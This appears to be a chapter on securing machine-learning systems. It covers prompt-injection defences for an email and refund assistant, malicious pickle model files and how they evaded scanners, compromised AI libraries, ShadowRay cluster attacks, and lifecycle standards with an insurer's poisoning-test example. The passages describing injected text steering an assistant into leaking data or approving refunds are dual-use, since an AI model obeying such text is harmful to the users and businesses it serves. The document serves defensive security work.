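A small company can start with a simpler defence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes defences that compare each proposed action with a written policy instead of tracking data. A rule that the assistant may send email only to the retailer's staff would take a few lines of code and would apply no matter what the model had read.

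### What a design review would have asked

A review before release could have started by listing the sources outsiders can write to. For Copilot, the list would have included the mailbox of any employee who accepted mail from strangers. For the retailer, it includes emails, product reviews, supplier documents and the notes field of the refund form, which is stored in the retailer's own database but contains whatever customers typed. It also includes memory if the system writes notes after reading any of these.

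Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system, including the assistant, may read, send or change only what its task requires. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The retailer's assistant could likewise have access only to the claim the clerk is working on, instead of every claim in the database. Willison (2025) warns against any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, so an assistant that reads customers' emails and confidential notes should have no means of contacting outside addresses, including by loading images. A fraudster could still trick the assistant into approving his refund if it has permission to approve refunds, because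 that attack doesn't require sending data out.

The review would then decide which actions need a person's confirmation. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. Asking for approval at every step would work badly because people who see hundreds of requests a day stop reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The retailer could let the assistant look up claims and draft replies freely, but require a clerk's approval before it pays a refund, writes to an outside address or saves a lasting memory based on a customer's text. The approval screen should show the amount and the recipient from the retailer's own records, since a summary written by the model may repeat what the fraudster wrote.

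## Third-party models, pipelines and cloud settings

The limits on the retailer's assistant only work if nobody has tampered with the software that enforces them, and the retailer wrote very little of that software. The same goes for its refund model. Even a model that a company trains on its own data and keeps secret usually depends on parts made by others. An intruder who controls one of those parts may not need to poison data or craft adversarial inputs.

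*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning operations, matches attacks to the stages of building, releasing and running a model. The table follows the order of those stages.

| Stage | Part | What an intruder who controls it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Pretrained model | The weights the company starts from, including any backdoor in them |
| Development | Library | Anything that a program using the library can reach |
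| Development | Notebook, a document that mixes code with notes and results | Anything that the person running it can reach |
| Training | Cluster, the group of machines that does the training | The code, the data and the finished weights |
| Release | Registry, the store of the company's model versions | Which version goes into use |
| Use | Serving interface, the program that passes inputs to the model and returns its answers | The inputs, the answers and the settings |

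The last two rows are easy to overlook because the intruder doesn't have to alter a model. Suppose the refund threshold is in a settings file on the serving machine. An intruder with access to that file can raise the threshold from 50 to 58 with one edit, whereas the fraudster needed 25 planted claims. Tests of the training data and the weights would find nothing wrong, and retraining wouldn't help if the file overrides the retrained model's threshold.

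### Model files that run code

Pickle is a common Python format for saving models. It stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file means carrying them out. The instructions can import and call Python functions, because complicated models sometimes need this. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how an attacker can use the same instructions:

1. One instruction imports a function that runs commands on the computer.
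2. Another calls the function with a command the attacker has chosen, such as one that downloads malware.
3. The rest can rebuild the model as usual, so the user may notice nothing.

The command runs before anyone gives the model an input. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other ways of saving models that are open to similar attacks, including joblib, dill and HDF5, so avoiding files labelled "pickle" isn't enough.

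Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, store data instead of instructions. A Safetensors file contains the name, shape and values of each block of weights. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. These formats protect only the weights file, so running a separate script that comes with a model is as risky as running any other code from a stranger.

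A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the weights, so a safe file format can't rule one out. Safetensors would store a refund threshold of 58 just as it would store one of 50. Converting a backdoored model from pickle to Safetensors removes any hidden commands but keeps the backdoor. If the conversion involves loading the pickle file, it needs an isolated machine.

Pickle remains common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories there that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

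A company that needs such a model can use a restricted loader, which carries out only instructions on an approved list. This also blocks some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, *PickleBall* (2025), rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in their own evaluation. Among YOLO models, which detect objects in images, it rejected 36 of 51.

### Malicious uploads and what the scanners missed

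Hugging Face scans pickle files with Picklescan, a tool that looks for dangerous functions. In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models that the scanner hadn't flagged, although each contained a command that would connect the user's computer to an attacker's server.

The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual format, which probably explains why the scanner, Picklescan, missed them. The files also began with the malicious command and contained a fault soon after it. Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so it would have run the command before reaching the fault. But Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions.

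ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test file. Picklescan flagged the intact version. After the researchers inserted one faulty byte near the end, the scanner reported an error but didn't flag the file as dangerous, and loading it still ran the planted code. A company could have avoided this weakness by rejecting every file its scanner couldn't finish reading.

Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and changed the scanner. The models looked like a trial of the method, and PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them because of their unusual compression. They are evidence that somebody uploaded working malware to a public repository, but not that it harmed anyone. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but its account of the faulty byte is specific enough for others to check.

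Qin and colleagues later compared three scanners, ModelScan, Fickling and Picklescan, and found two further gaps. First, none of them could scan files that packaged malicious instructions in a way the machine learning framework accepted but the scanners couldn't read. The second gap involved files that refer to a function by number and secretly change the table linking numbers to functions. Picklescan flagged all of these files, ModelScan read them but missed every attack, and Fickling couldn't read them.

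Picklescan also raised many false alarms, flagging 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). These included all 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. If one upload in 1,000 were malicious, a scanner with that error rate would raise about 250 false alarms for every malicious one, and staff would soon ignore it.

DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, follows the instructions without running the dangerous ones and judges their purpose from the surrounding steps. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones, which would cut the 250 false alarms to about seven. But the researchers built the test themselves, and a scanner that misses about 3% of similar attacks could still catch 92 out of 92. None of these scanners checks the weights for backdoors.

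### Compromised libraries in 2026

A company that never downloads an unfamiliar model can still install malware through a library it has used for years. In March 2026 this happened to users of LiteLLM, which lets an application switch between language models from different suppliers. Such a library often has access to the passwords, or keys, for all of them. The attack went through several organisations:

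1. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by the company Aqua. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack but hadn't cancelled all the old ones at once. The attackers may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.
2. LiteLLM's automated build process always fetched the latest version of Trivy, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains. The malicious version stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
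3. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.
4. Those versions collected cloud and database credentials from the computers that installed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* adds that the second version ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

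PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before administrators blocked the package. Many were probably repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of affected companies would be much lower. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

Malicious code was later found in PyTorch Lightning, a library used to train models. Lightning AI's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, confirms that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained the code, which appeared to steal credentials. The company announced this on 30 April and was still investigating the cause on 12 May. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the uploads to a compromised publisher account.

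The attacks continued into the autumn. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October hackers used stolen GitHub access tokens to both submit and approve malicious LiteLLM packages. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in November that attackers had released two malicious versions of the package in about half an hour.

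PyPI recommends that companies wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March, which were available for only a few hours. The delay works because researchers or less cautious users find the malware first. Security fixes should bypass the delay, or the company will stay exposed to flaws that attackers already know about.

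A lock file lists the exact version of every library along with a hash of each file, so the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. As with datasets, a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was harmless.

### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads work such as model training across many machines. Users send it jobs through an interface, and a job can contain any code. Version 2.52.0 added token authentication, which lets Ray reject jobs sent without a valid token. Before that, anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run commands on the cluster.

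Researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which makes Ray, called it and four related reports "bugs rather than vulnerabilities" in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed the other four. Anyscale maintains that it had already told customers in Ray's documentation to use the program only on a strictly controlled network, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*. The official record still marks the flaw as disputed.

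Many users didn't follow the documentation. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the number of servers compromised in that campaign in the thousands. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected machines on 28 March. Some owners may have taken their servers offline by then, or the two firms may have counted different things.

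A second campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025, may have begun as early as September 2024. The attackers first identified vulnerable servers by sending each server a job that would make it contact an address they controlled. They then used Ray's scheduling function to run their software on every machine in a cluster. To avoid notice, they limited the software to about 60% of the processors and gave it the name of an ordinary system process. The software also shut down rival criminals' mining programs. After GitLab removed the account the attackers used to distribute their code, they moved to GitHub within days.

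Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though the same article also gives the figure as over 200,000. Both figures include any server that outsiders could reach, whether or not attackers had broken in. The researchers confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys set up to observe attackers. Their company, Oligo, sells protection for such systems, so it has a reason to stress the larger number.

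The attackers mainly wanted computing power and credentials. But someone who can run their own jobs on a training cluster can usually also change the training code, or replace the weights when training finishes. The retailer would have to treat any model trained on an exposed cluster as suspect, even if the only malware it found was a cryptocurrency miner.

In version 2.52.0, Ray added an access token, a secret that users must supply with each request, but Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default. According to Ray's newer documentation, tokens are on by default for clusters on a single computer from version 2.59, and for all clusters from version 2.61. Companies running older versions have to upgrade or turn the feature on themselves. They still need to keep the cluster off the public internet, because all its users share one token and one careless user can leak it.

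### Separate accounts for training, release and serving

An intruder with a valid login can attack a machine learning platform without exploiting a software flaw. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites IBM X-Force research which found that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on three commercial platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. The damage an intruder can do with a stolen login depends on the account's permissions.

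The retailer could divide the work among three accounts:

- The training account reads a saved snapshot of the claims and adds a new model to the registry as a candidate. It can't replace an existing version or put one into use.
- The release account marks a candidate as approved for use. Nobody uses it for everyday work.
- The serving account reads the approved model and the claim in front of it. It can't change the registry or the training data.

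An intruder who takes over the serving machine can still alter its answers, but can't poison the next version or replace the stored model. Rebuilding the machine from the registry's copy would remove the intruder's changes. Someone with the training account can submit a backdoored candidate, but needs the release account to deploy it. If the retailer logs every action, it can also see which account made each change.

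The October attack on LiteLLM shows how such a division can fail. The approval step didn't stop the attackers because their stolen credentials let them both submit and approve packages. The retailer's release account should therefore have its own login and be used from a separate device, or one infected laptop could give an intruder all three accounts. The log records which account acted, but not whether its owner was using it.

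The serving interface also needs its own login check. TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, requires a token by default. But PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* carries a notice that the project is not actively maintained and has no planned security patches. A company that checked only the default setting would approve software whose future flaws may never be fixed.

### What an inventory or a signature proves

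A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every part of a system with its version and source. For the refund model, the list should include the pretrained model, the libraries, the data snapshot and the serving software, with a hash for each file. It should also record whether anyone still maintains each part.

An inventory lets the retailer find out quickly whether a newly reported problem affects it, though it doesn't prove that any part is safe. The list has to be complete and exact for this to work. The Lightning advisory, for example, names the package "pytorch-lightning", but Snyk found that the compromised package was "lightning" and that the separately installed "pytorch-lightning" was clean. A team that searched its inventory for only one of the names might have missed an infected machine.

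Signing a model works like signing a dataset. The developer computes a hash of each model file and signs the hashes with a private key, and the serving system loads a file only if its signature matches. The signature proves that the files haven't changed since somebody with that key signed them. It would reveal that an intruder had replaced the weights in the registry, but not that the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it. A signature also doesn't make an unknown publisher trustworthy, since the person who uploaded the two malicious models to Hugging Face could have signed them too.

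Signatures are also unreliable if attackers obtain the signing key. In April 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in the automated build process of elementary-data, a package for monitoring machine learning systems. They stole signing keys and account tokens and published a version almost indistinguishable from the official one, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*. The malicious version stayed available for about 12 hours.

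A build attestation is a signed record of which automated process produced a package. PyPI recommends that developers publish through a system that creates these records and uses short-lived credentials, so that a stolen credential soon stops working. Users can then notice a release that didn't come from the usual process. This helps against someone who uploads a package directly from a stolen publisher account, as may have happened with PyTorch Lightning. It helps less if attackers control the pipeline, because their release would carry a valid attestation from the usual process.

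### Whether these are AI security failures

Most of these attacks would have worked just as well on an accounting system, because they relied on familiar problems such as an open administrative interface, a stolen publishing credential and a file that runs commands. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source cloud software, includes the Hugging Face uploads in its catalogue of software supply chain attacks. CNCF's *nullifAI* classifies them as an abuse of trust and signing. Similarly, IBM found that compromised interfaces and cloud settings were the leading causes of AI incidents.

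A security team already has the skills and tools to find exposed servers, remove old credentials and control which packages staff install. Treating these problems as ordinary security failures gives the work to that team. If the company labels a Ray cluster "AI", the security team may leave it to data scientists who have never had to secure a server.

Makers and users disagree on the same question. In December 2025 the CVE programme, which assigns identifiers to software flaws, withdrew a second identifier, this one for Ray's access token being off by default. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the setting wasn't a valid vulnerability under the maker's own security model. The position of Anyscale, Ray's maker, is reasonable in one respect, because Ray is meant to run users' code and no patch can remove that ability. But leaving security to the users meant that thousands of companies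 each had to read the warning and act on it, whereas Anyscale could protect new installations by changing one default. Platform providers can also set safer defaults for their customers. Red Hat's OpenShift AI, for instance, restricts network access and requires authentication for Ray clusters by default.

However, ordinary security work can end too early. Lightning AI advised affected users to replace their credentials, rebuild their machines from a clean state and return to version 2.6.1. Suppose the retailer had retrained its refund model while the malicious version was installed. It could follow all that advice and still load the same weights onto the clean machine. The known malware stole credentials, so the weights are probably unaffected, but an intruder could have used those credentials to edit the claims table or the registry. The security team can work out from the logs which accounts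 the intruder could have used and when. The data scientists then have to decide which models could have changed during that period, and either restore versions from before it began or retrain on a snapshot they trust.

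## A secure development lifecycle, stage by stage

After a break-in, the security team and data scientists can trace and repair the damage only if someone has already kept logs, saved snapshots and decided who restores what. A secure development lifecycle assigns such tasks to each stage of a system's life, so staff do them even when nobody suspects an attack.

### From Code Red to models

In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software by exploiting a mistake in a single line of code that ran by default. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired its security experts with developers to fix known security bugs. Its Security Development Lifecycle grew out of that work. By 2020, according to Kumar and colleagues, 122 organisations had adopted the lifecycle in some form.

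Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, also write that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. They took these figures from another source and don't explain how the vulnerabilities were counted, which could matter a great deal. If the XP count covered 20 months and the Vista count 11, the total would fall by 45% even if the monthly rate of reports stayed the same. Product versions also differ in how many people use them and how hard researchers search them for flaws. The lifecycle may well have helped a lot, but these figures can't show how much, and they don't involve machine learning models.

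Kumar and colleagues checked which parts of the lifecycle carried over to machine learning models and found 12 gaps. Developers had no shared catalogue of attacks, little guidance on secure coding, and few tools for finding a weakness without running the model. Security staff had no useful logs from machine learning systems and no common format for detection rules. Before release, companies lacked automated attack tests, teams that attack a model on purpose, and secure sites where customers could inspect the model. Once an attack was under way, they lacked severity scores, response plans, forensic methods and a way to repair the model. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has since done much to fill the first gap. Repair and severity scoring are harder, partly because of how models work.

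### What the European standard requires

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* sets out 13 principles in five phases that cover a model's whole life. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it in December 2025 as the standard EN 304 223.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a "shall" | Example of a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | Analyse threats to the system | Build in ways for people to oversee it |
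| Development | 5 | Test every model before release | Use independent security testers |
| Deployment | 1 | Tell users about limitations and likely failures | Help users during an incident |
| Maintenance | 2 | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs |
| End of life | 1 | Delete data and settings securely | None |

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company can therefore conform to the standard without hiring an independent tester or reading its own logs. It must have a tested recovery plan, but is only advised to make sure that it can restore a known good state, without which most recovery plans would be useless.

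The standard's wording is least clear about retraining. Developers shall repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. They should treat "major" updates as new versions and test them again, but ETSI doesn't define "major". A developer could therefore call monthly retraining routine maintenance, although every retrained model is arguably a newly released model, which the developer shall test. The standard also sets no pass marks, so a company that finds a model weak in testing must decide for itself whether to release it.

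### British and American guidance

In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA, with partner agencies from other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which covers design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The NCSC says the guidelines are for providers of AI systems, including those who build on other people's tools. The ETSI standard refers to them under seven of its 13 principles, so a company that follows the standard will address many of the same issues. The standard also adds a disposal phase and separates requirements from recommendations, which makes it easier to write into a contract.

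The closest American document is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It supplements NIST's general *Secure Software Development Framework*, and developers need to use the two together. The framework groups its practices under preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The supplement adds advice for models, such as protecting stored weights as carefully as source code.

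Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, whereas ETSI includes both. They also wrote for generative AI and other large general-purpose models, so a company with a small classifier would have to adapt the advice. They describe it as a starting point rather than a checklist. That lets a team skip tasks that don't suit its project, but makes it hard for a customer to tell whether a supplier has followed the document.

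NIST has been working on more specific documents, but its public notices through autumn 2026 show drafts and plans rather than finished profiles:

- Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft in December 2025. It drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) shows that the agency was still revising it the following spring.
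- In January 2026, NIST (2026) outlined a list of security controls for predictive models. It planned a public draft by mid-2026 and a final version in 2027. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October, records a change of name but no such draft.
- Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, drafted a new edition of the general framework. NIST aimed to finish it by 31 March 2026, but in mid-April NIST still listed version 1.1 as final.
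- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next taxonomy of attacks, which concentrates on agents. Comments are open until 18 December.

A company that needs a finished text covering the whole lifecycle can therefore use ETSI's. The January outline is still worth reading for one of its examples, a model that screens job applications and learns from the employer's later interviews and hires. Strangers write the model's inputs, and staff decisions become its training data. Many companies have this combination without recognising the risk.

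### Deciding whether to build an insurer's claims model

An insurer with such a model receives 10,000 car repair claims a month. The model sends about 6,000 to a fast track, where a clerk glances at the documents and pays, and the rest to investigators. The insurer retrains the model every month on its staff's decisions. Under ETSI's definitions, the insurer is the developer, operator and data custodian, so it can't leave any of those duties to a supplier.

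Its threat model names three likely attackers:

- A customer who inflates one claim. He controls the description, the photographs and the amount, and learns which route his claim took from how quickly the insurer pays.
- A garage that files 40 claims a month for its customers. It can compare many results, and its claims also end up in the training data.
- An investigator who clears false claims for friends. He knows the company's rules, and his decisions become training labels.

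The garage needs the most attention because it can both probe the model and influence its training. The threat model therefore sets a testable limit: "a garage that rewrites a fraudulent claim 20 times gets it onto the fast track less than 5% of the time". The NCSC also advises teams to plan how they would detect a rise in errors, since they can't rely on the model to report them. ETSI requires the insurer to revisit the analysis whenever it introduces or changes a setting.

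The next document is a decision record, because ETSI requires a company to write down the business need and the security risks before it decides to build. Suppose a simple rule based on the amount and the customer's history already fast-tracks 4,500 claims a month, and the model would add 1,500 more. If each avoided investigation saves £40, the model would save £60,000 a month before any losses from attacks. At £2,000 per successful fraud, 30 extra frauds a month would cancel the saving.

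The insurer might reasonably decide to keep the rule. Fraudsters can learn to get around a rule too, but they can't change it by filing claims. If the insurer goes ahead with the model, the decision record should cap the amount the model may fast-track, say at £3,000, so that no adversarial input can obtain a large payment without an investigation.

### Data requirements and separate environments

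As first proposed, the model would learn from all staff decisions, including the clerks' payments. That would create the same feedback loop as in the retailer's refund model, because a fraudulent claim that a clerk pays after a glance would count as honest.

The insurer's data specification therefore accepts only investigators' findings as labels. To include ordinary claims, the system sends investigators a random 2% of fast-tracked claims, about 120 a month, which brings the total to 4,120 labels a month. The specification limits each garage to 1% of them, or 41, and requires the name of the person who made each decision. These rules hinder poisoning from outside and make it easier to find later.

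They do less against a dishonest investigator, who might handle 80 claims a month. If ten of those are false clearances and a colleague rechecks four of the 80 at random, the colleague has a 42% chance of catching at least one. After three such months the chance is about 81%. Rechecking more claims would catch the investigator sooner but leave colleagues less time for new ones.

An access plan then lists who can read or change what in each part of the system. ETSI requires separate development environments, and allows private training data only there and in the training environment. This is harder to arrange for a model that learns from its own use, because live claims become next month's training data. The insurer can let the live system add claims to the training store but not read or change what is already there. An intruder who takes over the live system could still add false records,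 but couldn't rewrite old ones or copy two years of customer data.

### Release tests with pass marks

A test plan should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team under pressure to release will tend to find that whatever score it got is acceptable. The insurer trains on the last two years of labels, about 99,000 in all, and could use these tests:

| Test | Pass mark | What a failure may reveal |
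|---|---|---|
| Route 1,000 confirmed frauds that claims staff can't edit | At most 50 reach the fast track | Crude poisoning, or an ordinary decline |
| Rewrite 200 frauds that the model catches, up to 20 times each, changing only what a claimant controls | At most 4 reach the fast track | Evasion |
| Retrain a copy with 984 planted labels from one garage | At most 10 more of the 1,000 frauds reach the fast track | Vulnerability to poisoning |
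| Route 5,000 fixed claims with the new and previous versions | At most 50 change route | A tampered or unexpectedly different model |
| Submit claims with missing or impossible values | All go to an investigator | Evasion by malformed input |

The poisoning test uses 984 labels because a garage limited to 41 a month could supply that many in two years. Testing with only 41 would make the monthly limit look much safer than it is.

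A pass mark of four successful attacks in 200 is stricter than the 5% success rate that the threat model tolerates, because a test only samples the possible attacks. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is lower. If the pass mark were ten, which is 5% of 200, the same model would pass more often than not.

However, a model with a true rate of 3%, which is good enough for the insurer, would fail this strict test about 72% of the time. With 1,000 rewritten claims and a pass mark of 38, the same model would fail only about 6% of the time. The insurer has to choose between paying for a larger test and rejecting many acceptable models. All these figures also assume that real fraudsters rewrite claims about as well as the tester does.

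ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. This makes the most sense for the rewriting test, because the developers know which tricks they have already defended against and may not try others. The remaining tests can run automatically after every retraining.

### Logs and monthly retraining

For each claim, the log records the model version, the score, the route and any staff override. It also records every change to the settings. The insurer can use the log to look for garages that are probing the model. Suppose an average garage files 40 claims a month and 24 reach the fast track. An alarm set at 34 fast-tracked claims a month would go off by chance once or twice a year across 200 garages, if all of them were alike. Real garages differ, so the insurer would do better to compare each one with its own past. A garage that raises its fast-track rate slowly could still avoid the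 alarm.

The insurer also needs its own definition of a major update, which could be any change to the features, the algorithm or the data sources. It can run the automatic tests on every monthly version and repeat the full set, including the independent rewriting test, after each major update. With that definition alone, a garage that poisons the model slowly could change the route of 50 of the 5,000 fixed claims each month without failing a test, and as many as 600 would have changed by the end of the year.

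The change record should therefore compare each version with both the last fully tested one and the previous month's. If more than 150 routes have changed since the full test, the update counts as major. A steady shift of 50 a month in new claims would trigger a full test in the fourth month. Legitimate changes, such as new car models or higher repair prices, also count toward the limit, so some full tests will find nothing wrong.

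### Responding to an attack on the model

At the end of September an investigator notices 14 inflated claims from one garage, all with similar wording and all paid through the fast track. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains why looking for an unusual login or a changed file, as staff would after an ordinary break-in, may not work. The poisoning may have happened months earlier, and its effects can look like normal changes in the data. The article recommends written procedures for checking a model and tracing its training data, practice exercises, and investigators who understand machine learning. It is general legal guidance, without data on whether such preparation shortens incidents.

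ETSI requires an incident plan that the company has tested. The insurer's plan could work as follows:

1. Stop retraining and switch to the simple rule that the insurer used before the model. Investigators will then receive 5,500 claims a month instead of 4,000, so the plan has to say who will handle the extra 1,500.
2. Copy the model files, training snapshots and logs before anyone changes them.
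3. Run the 14 claims through every stored version of the model. If June's version sends them to an investigator and July's fast-tracks them, the cause probably entered with July's retraining.
4. List the claims that the affected versions fast-tracked, about 18,000 in three months. Investigate all those from the same garage and a random 300 of the others. If none of the 300 is fraudulent, the fraud rate among the others is probably below 1%.

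The plan shortens the time in which the garage can profit from the attack, though it doesn't prevent it. The third step also helps distinguish poisoning from evasion. If every stored version fast-tracks the 14 claims, the garage probably found a weakness that the model has always had, and restoring an older version wouldn't fix it.

Kumar and colleagues point out that an attack is difficult to contain when other systems depend on the model. For example, the insurer may use the model's score when setting aside money for future payments, so switching the model off could disrupt the accounts. An exercise would reveal such dependencies before a real attack. The insurer's lawyers should also settle in advance whether it has a legal duty to report an incident.

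Official guidance on AI incident response is still being planned. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to adapt its general incident guide to AI after a workshop with more than 400 participants. One part would cover security incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. That division would suit the insurer, which may not know for days whether it has been attacked or has trained a bad model.

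### Rollback and disposal

A version register lists each model version's file hash, data snapshot, code and test results. If July's retraining introduced the poison, the insurer can use the register to find which June files to restore. It should practise restoring a version at least once, because a model file is no use if the software that runs it has changed. It also has to keep old versions for longer than it might take to discover an attack. If it kept only the last three, by the end of September it would have only the poisoned versions from July, August and September.

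The insurer may prefer to use June's version for only a few days while it retrains on snapshots without the garage's claims, and then test the retrained model as a new version.

At the end of the model's life, ETSI requires the insurer to involve the people responsible for the data and to delete the data and settings securely. A disposal record shows what staff deleted, when and from which systems, including backups and developers' laptops. Disposal makes the next model harder to attack, because a fraudster could use the old weights as a surrogate for it. A fraudster might also extract customers' information from the old weights.

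However, deleting snapshots early can destroy evidence. If the insurer discovers next year that the garage had been poisoning the model since the spring, it will need the old snapshots to find out which versions were trained on the poisoned data. The insurer could keep each snapshot in restricted storage for two years and then delete it, unless an investigation is open or the law requires a different period.

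### Where software practice fits badly

Microsoft could fix the flaw behind Code Red by correcting a line of code and sending the correction to every customer. The insurer's model can't be fixed this way, because no single line makes it treat the garage as trustworthy. Retraining may remove the weakness, but it also changes other decisions, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily show that a repaired model no longer has the vulnerability and still works as well as before.

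The quickest fix is therefore often outside the model. The insurer can send every claim from the garage to an investigator the same day, but this doesn't stop another garage from using the same wording. ETSI asks developers to provide updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans where they can't.

Severity is also hard to score. Ordinary software flaws receive a score out of 10, which helps a company decide what to fix first. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues were unsure how such scores should reflect the risk and impact of attacks on models. Flaws in AI products now receive scores, but organisations can disagree about them, as Microsoft and the US vulnerability database did over EchoLeak. Nobody outside the insurer will score a weakness in its private model.

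The insurer can instead rank weaknesses by expected loss:

$$\text{monthly loss}=\text{attempts}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{loss per success}$$

A trick that is tried 40 times a month, works 5% of the time and costs the insurer £2,000 per success has an expected loss of £4,000 a month. A backdoor that one employee uses five times a month, with a 95% success rate and £3,000 lost per successful claim, has an expected loss of £14,250 a month. The insurer should deal with the backdoor first, even though far fewer people can use it. The number of attempts is usually a guess, so these estimates are better for comparing weaknesses than for setting a budget.

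Testing is also weaker than it is for code. Tests only sample behaviour in both cases, but software developers also have tools that follow the paths through the code and look for known kinds of mistakes. Kumar and colleagues found that comparable tools for models were much less developed. NIST presents its mathematical proof about guardrails and prompts as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. The proof doesn't settle what testing can establish about a claims classifier, but continuous monitoring makes sense there too, because fraudsters keep changing their methods after the test.

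Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a team can record every version of its code, but the weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that shaped them. They advise organisations to document what their secure development practices don't cover. The insurer's list might include how each label affected the weights and any fraud tactic its testers never tried.

### Measuring progress with a maturity model

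A maturity model helps an organisation judge how well established its practices are. *MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposes one for machine learning security, with 19 practices across nine phases of development. Each practice has three levels. For example, one practice is hardening models, which makes them more resistant to attack. A company at level 1 hardens its models ad hoc. At level 2 it has a standard method for every model, and at level 3 hardening is part of training by design.

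The insurer could use the levels to find neglected areas, such as careful testing but no plan for incidents. Jedrzejewski and colleagues don't expect every company to reach level 3 in everything. A high level isn't evidence that a model resists attack, because the levels mostly describe how consistently a company does something, and a company can apply a weak defence consistently. The insurer could reach level 3 in hardening and still fail its own rewriting test. The proposal was also an early draft that its authors had yet to try out with companies.

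### A smaller version for a team of three

A small insurer with three developers can't maintain all these documents, and the same people will build, test and run the model. The insurer can still do a reduced version of most tasks.

| Task | What three people can do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and decision record | Write one page, with a cap on payments | A view from outside the team |
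| Data specification | Save a dated snapshot each month, with the source of every label | Regular rechecks of investigators' decisions |
| Separate environments | Use a separate login for release | Protection from a dishonest developer |
| Release tests | Automate the basic tests and ask a claims investigator to rewrite 50 frauds | A skilled attacker and a precise result |
| Logs | Record every decision and review unusual garages monthly | Quick detection |
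| Updates | Compare each version with the previous one and the last fully tested one | Frequent full tests |
| Incident plan | Write one page, with instructions for switching to the simple rule | Forensic skills and cover at night |
| Rollback and disposal | Keep 12 versions and set a date for deleting each one | The ability to trace older attacks |

The loss is clearest in the smaller rewriting test, where the true success rate could still be nearly 6% even if none of the 50 rewritten claims gets through. The investigator knows how fraudsters behave, which may matter more here than technical skill, but is unlikely to look for a weakness in the software around the model.

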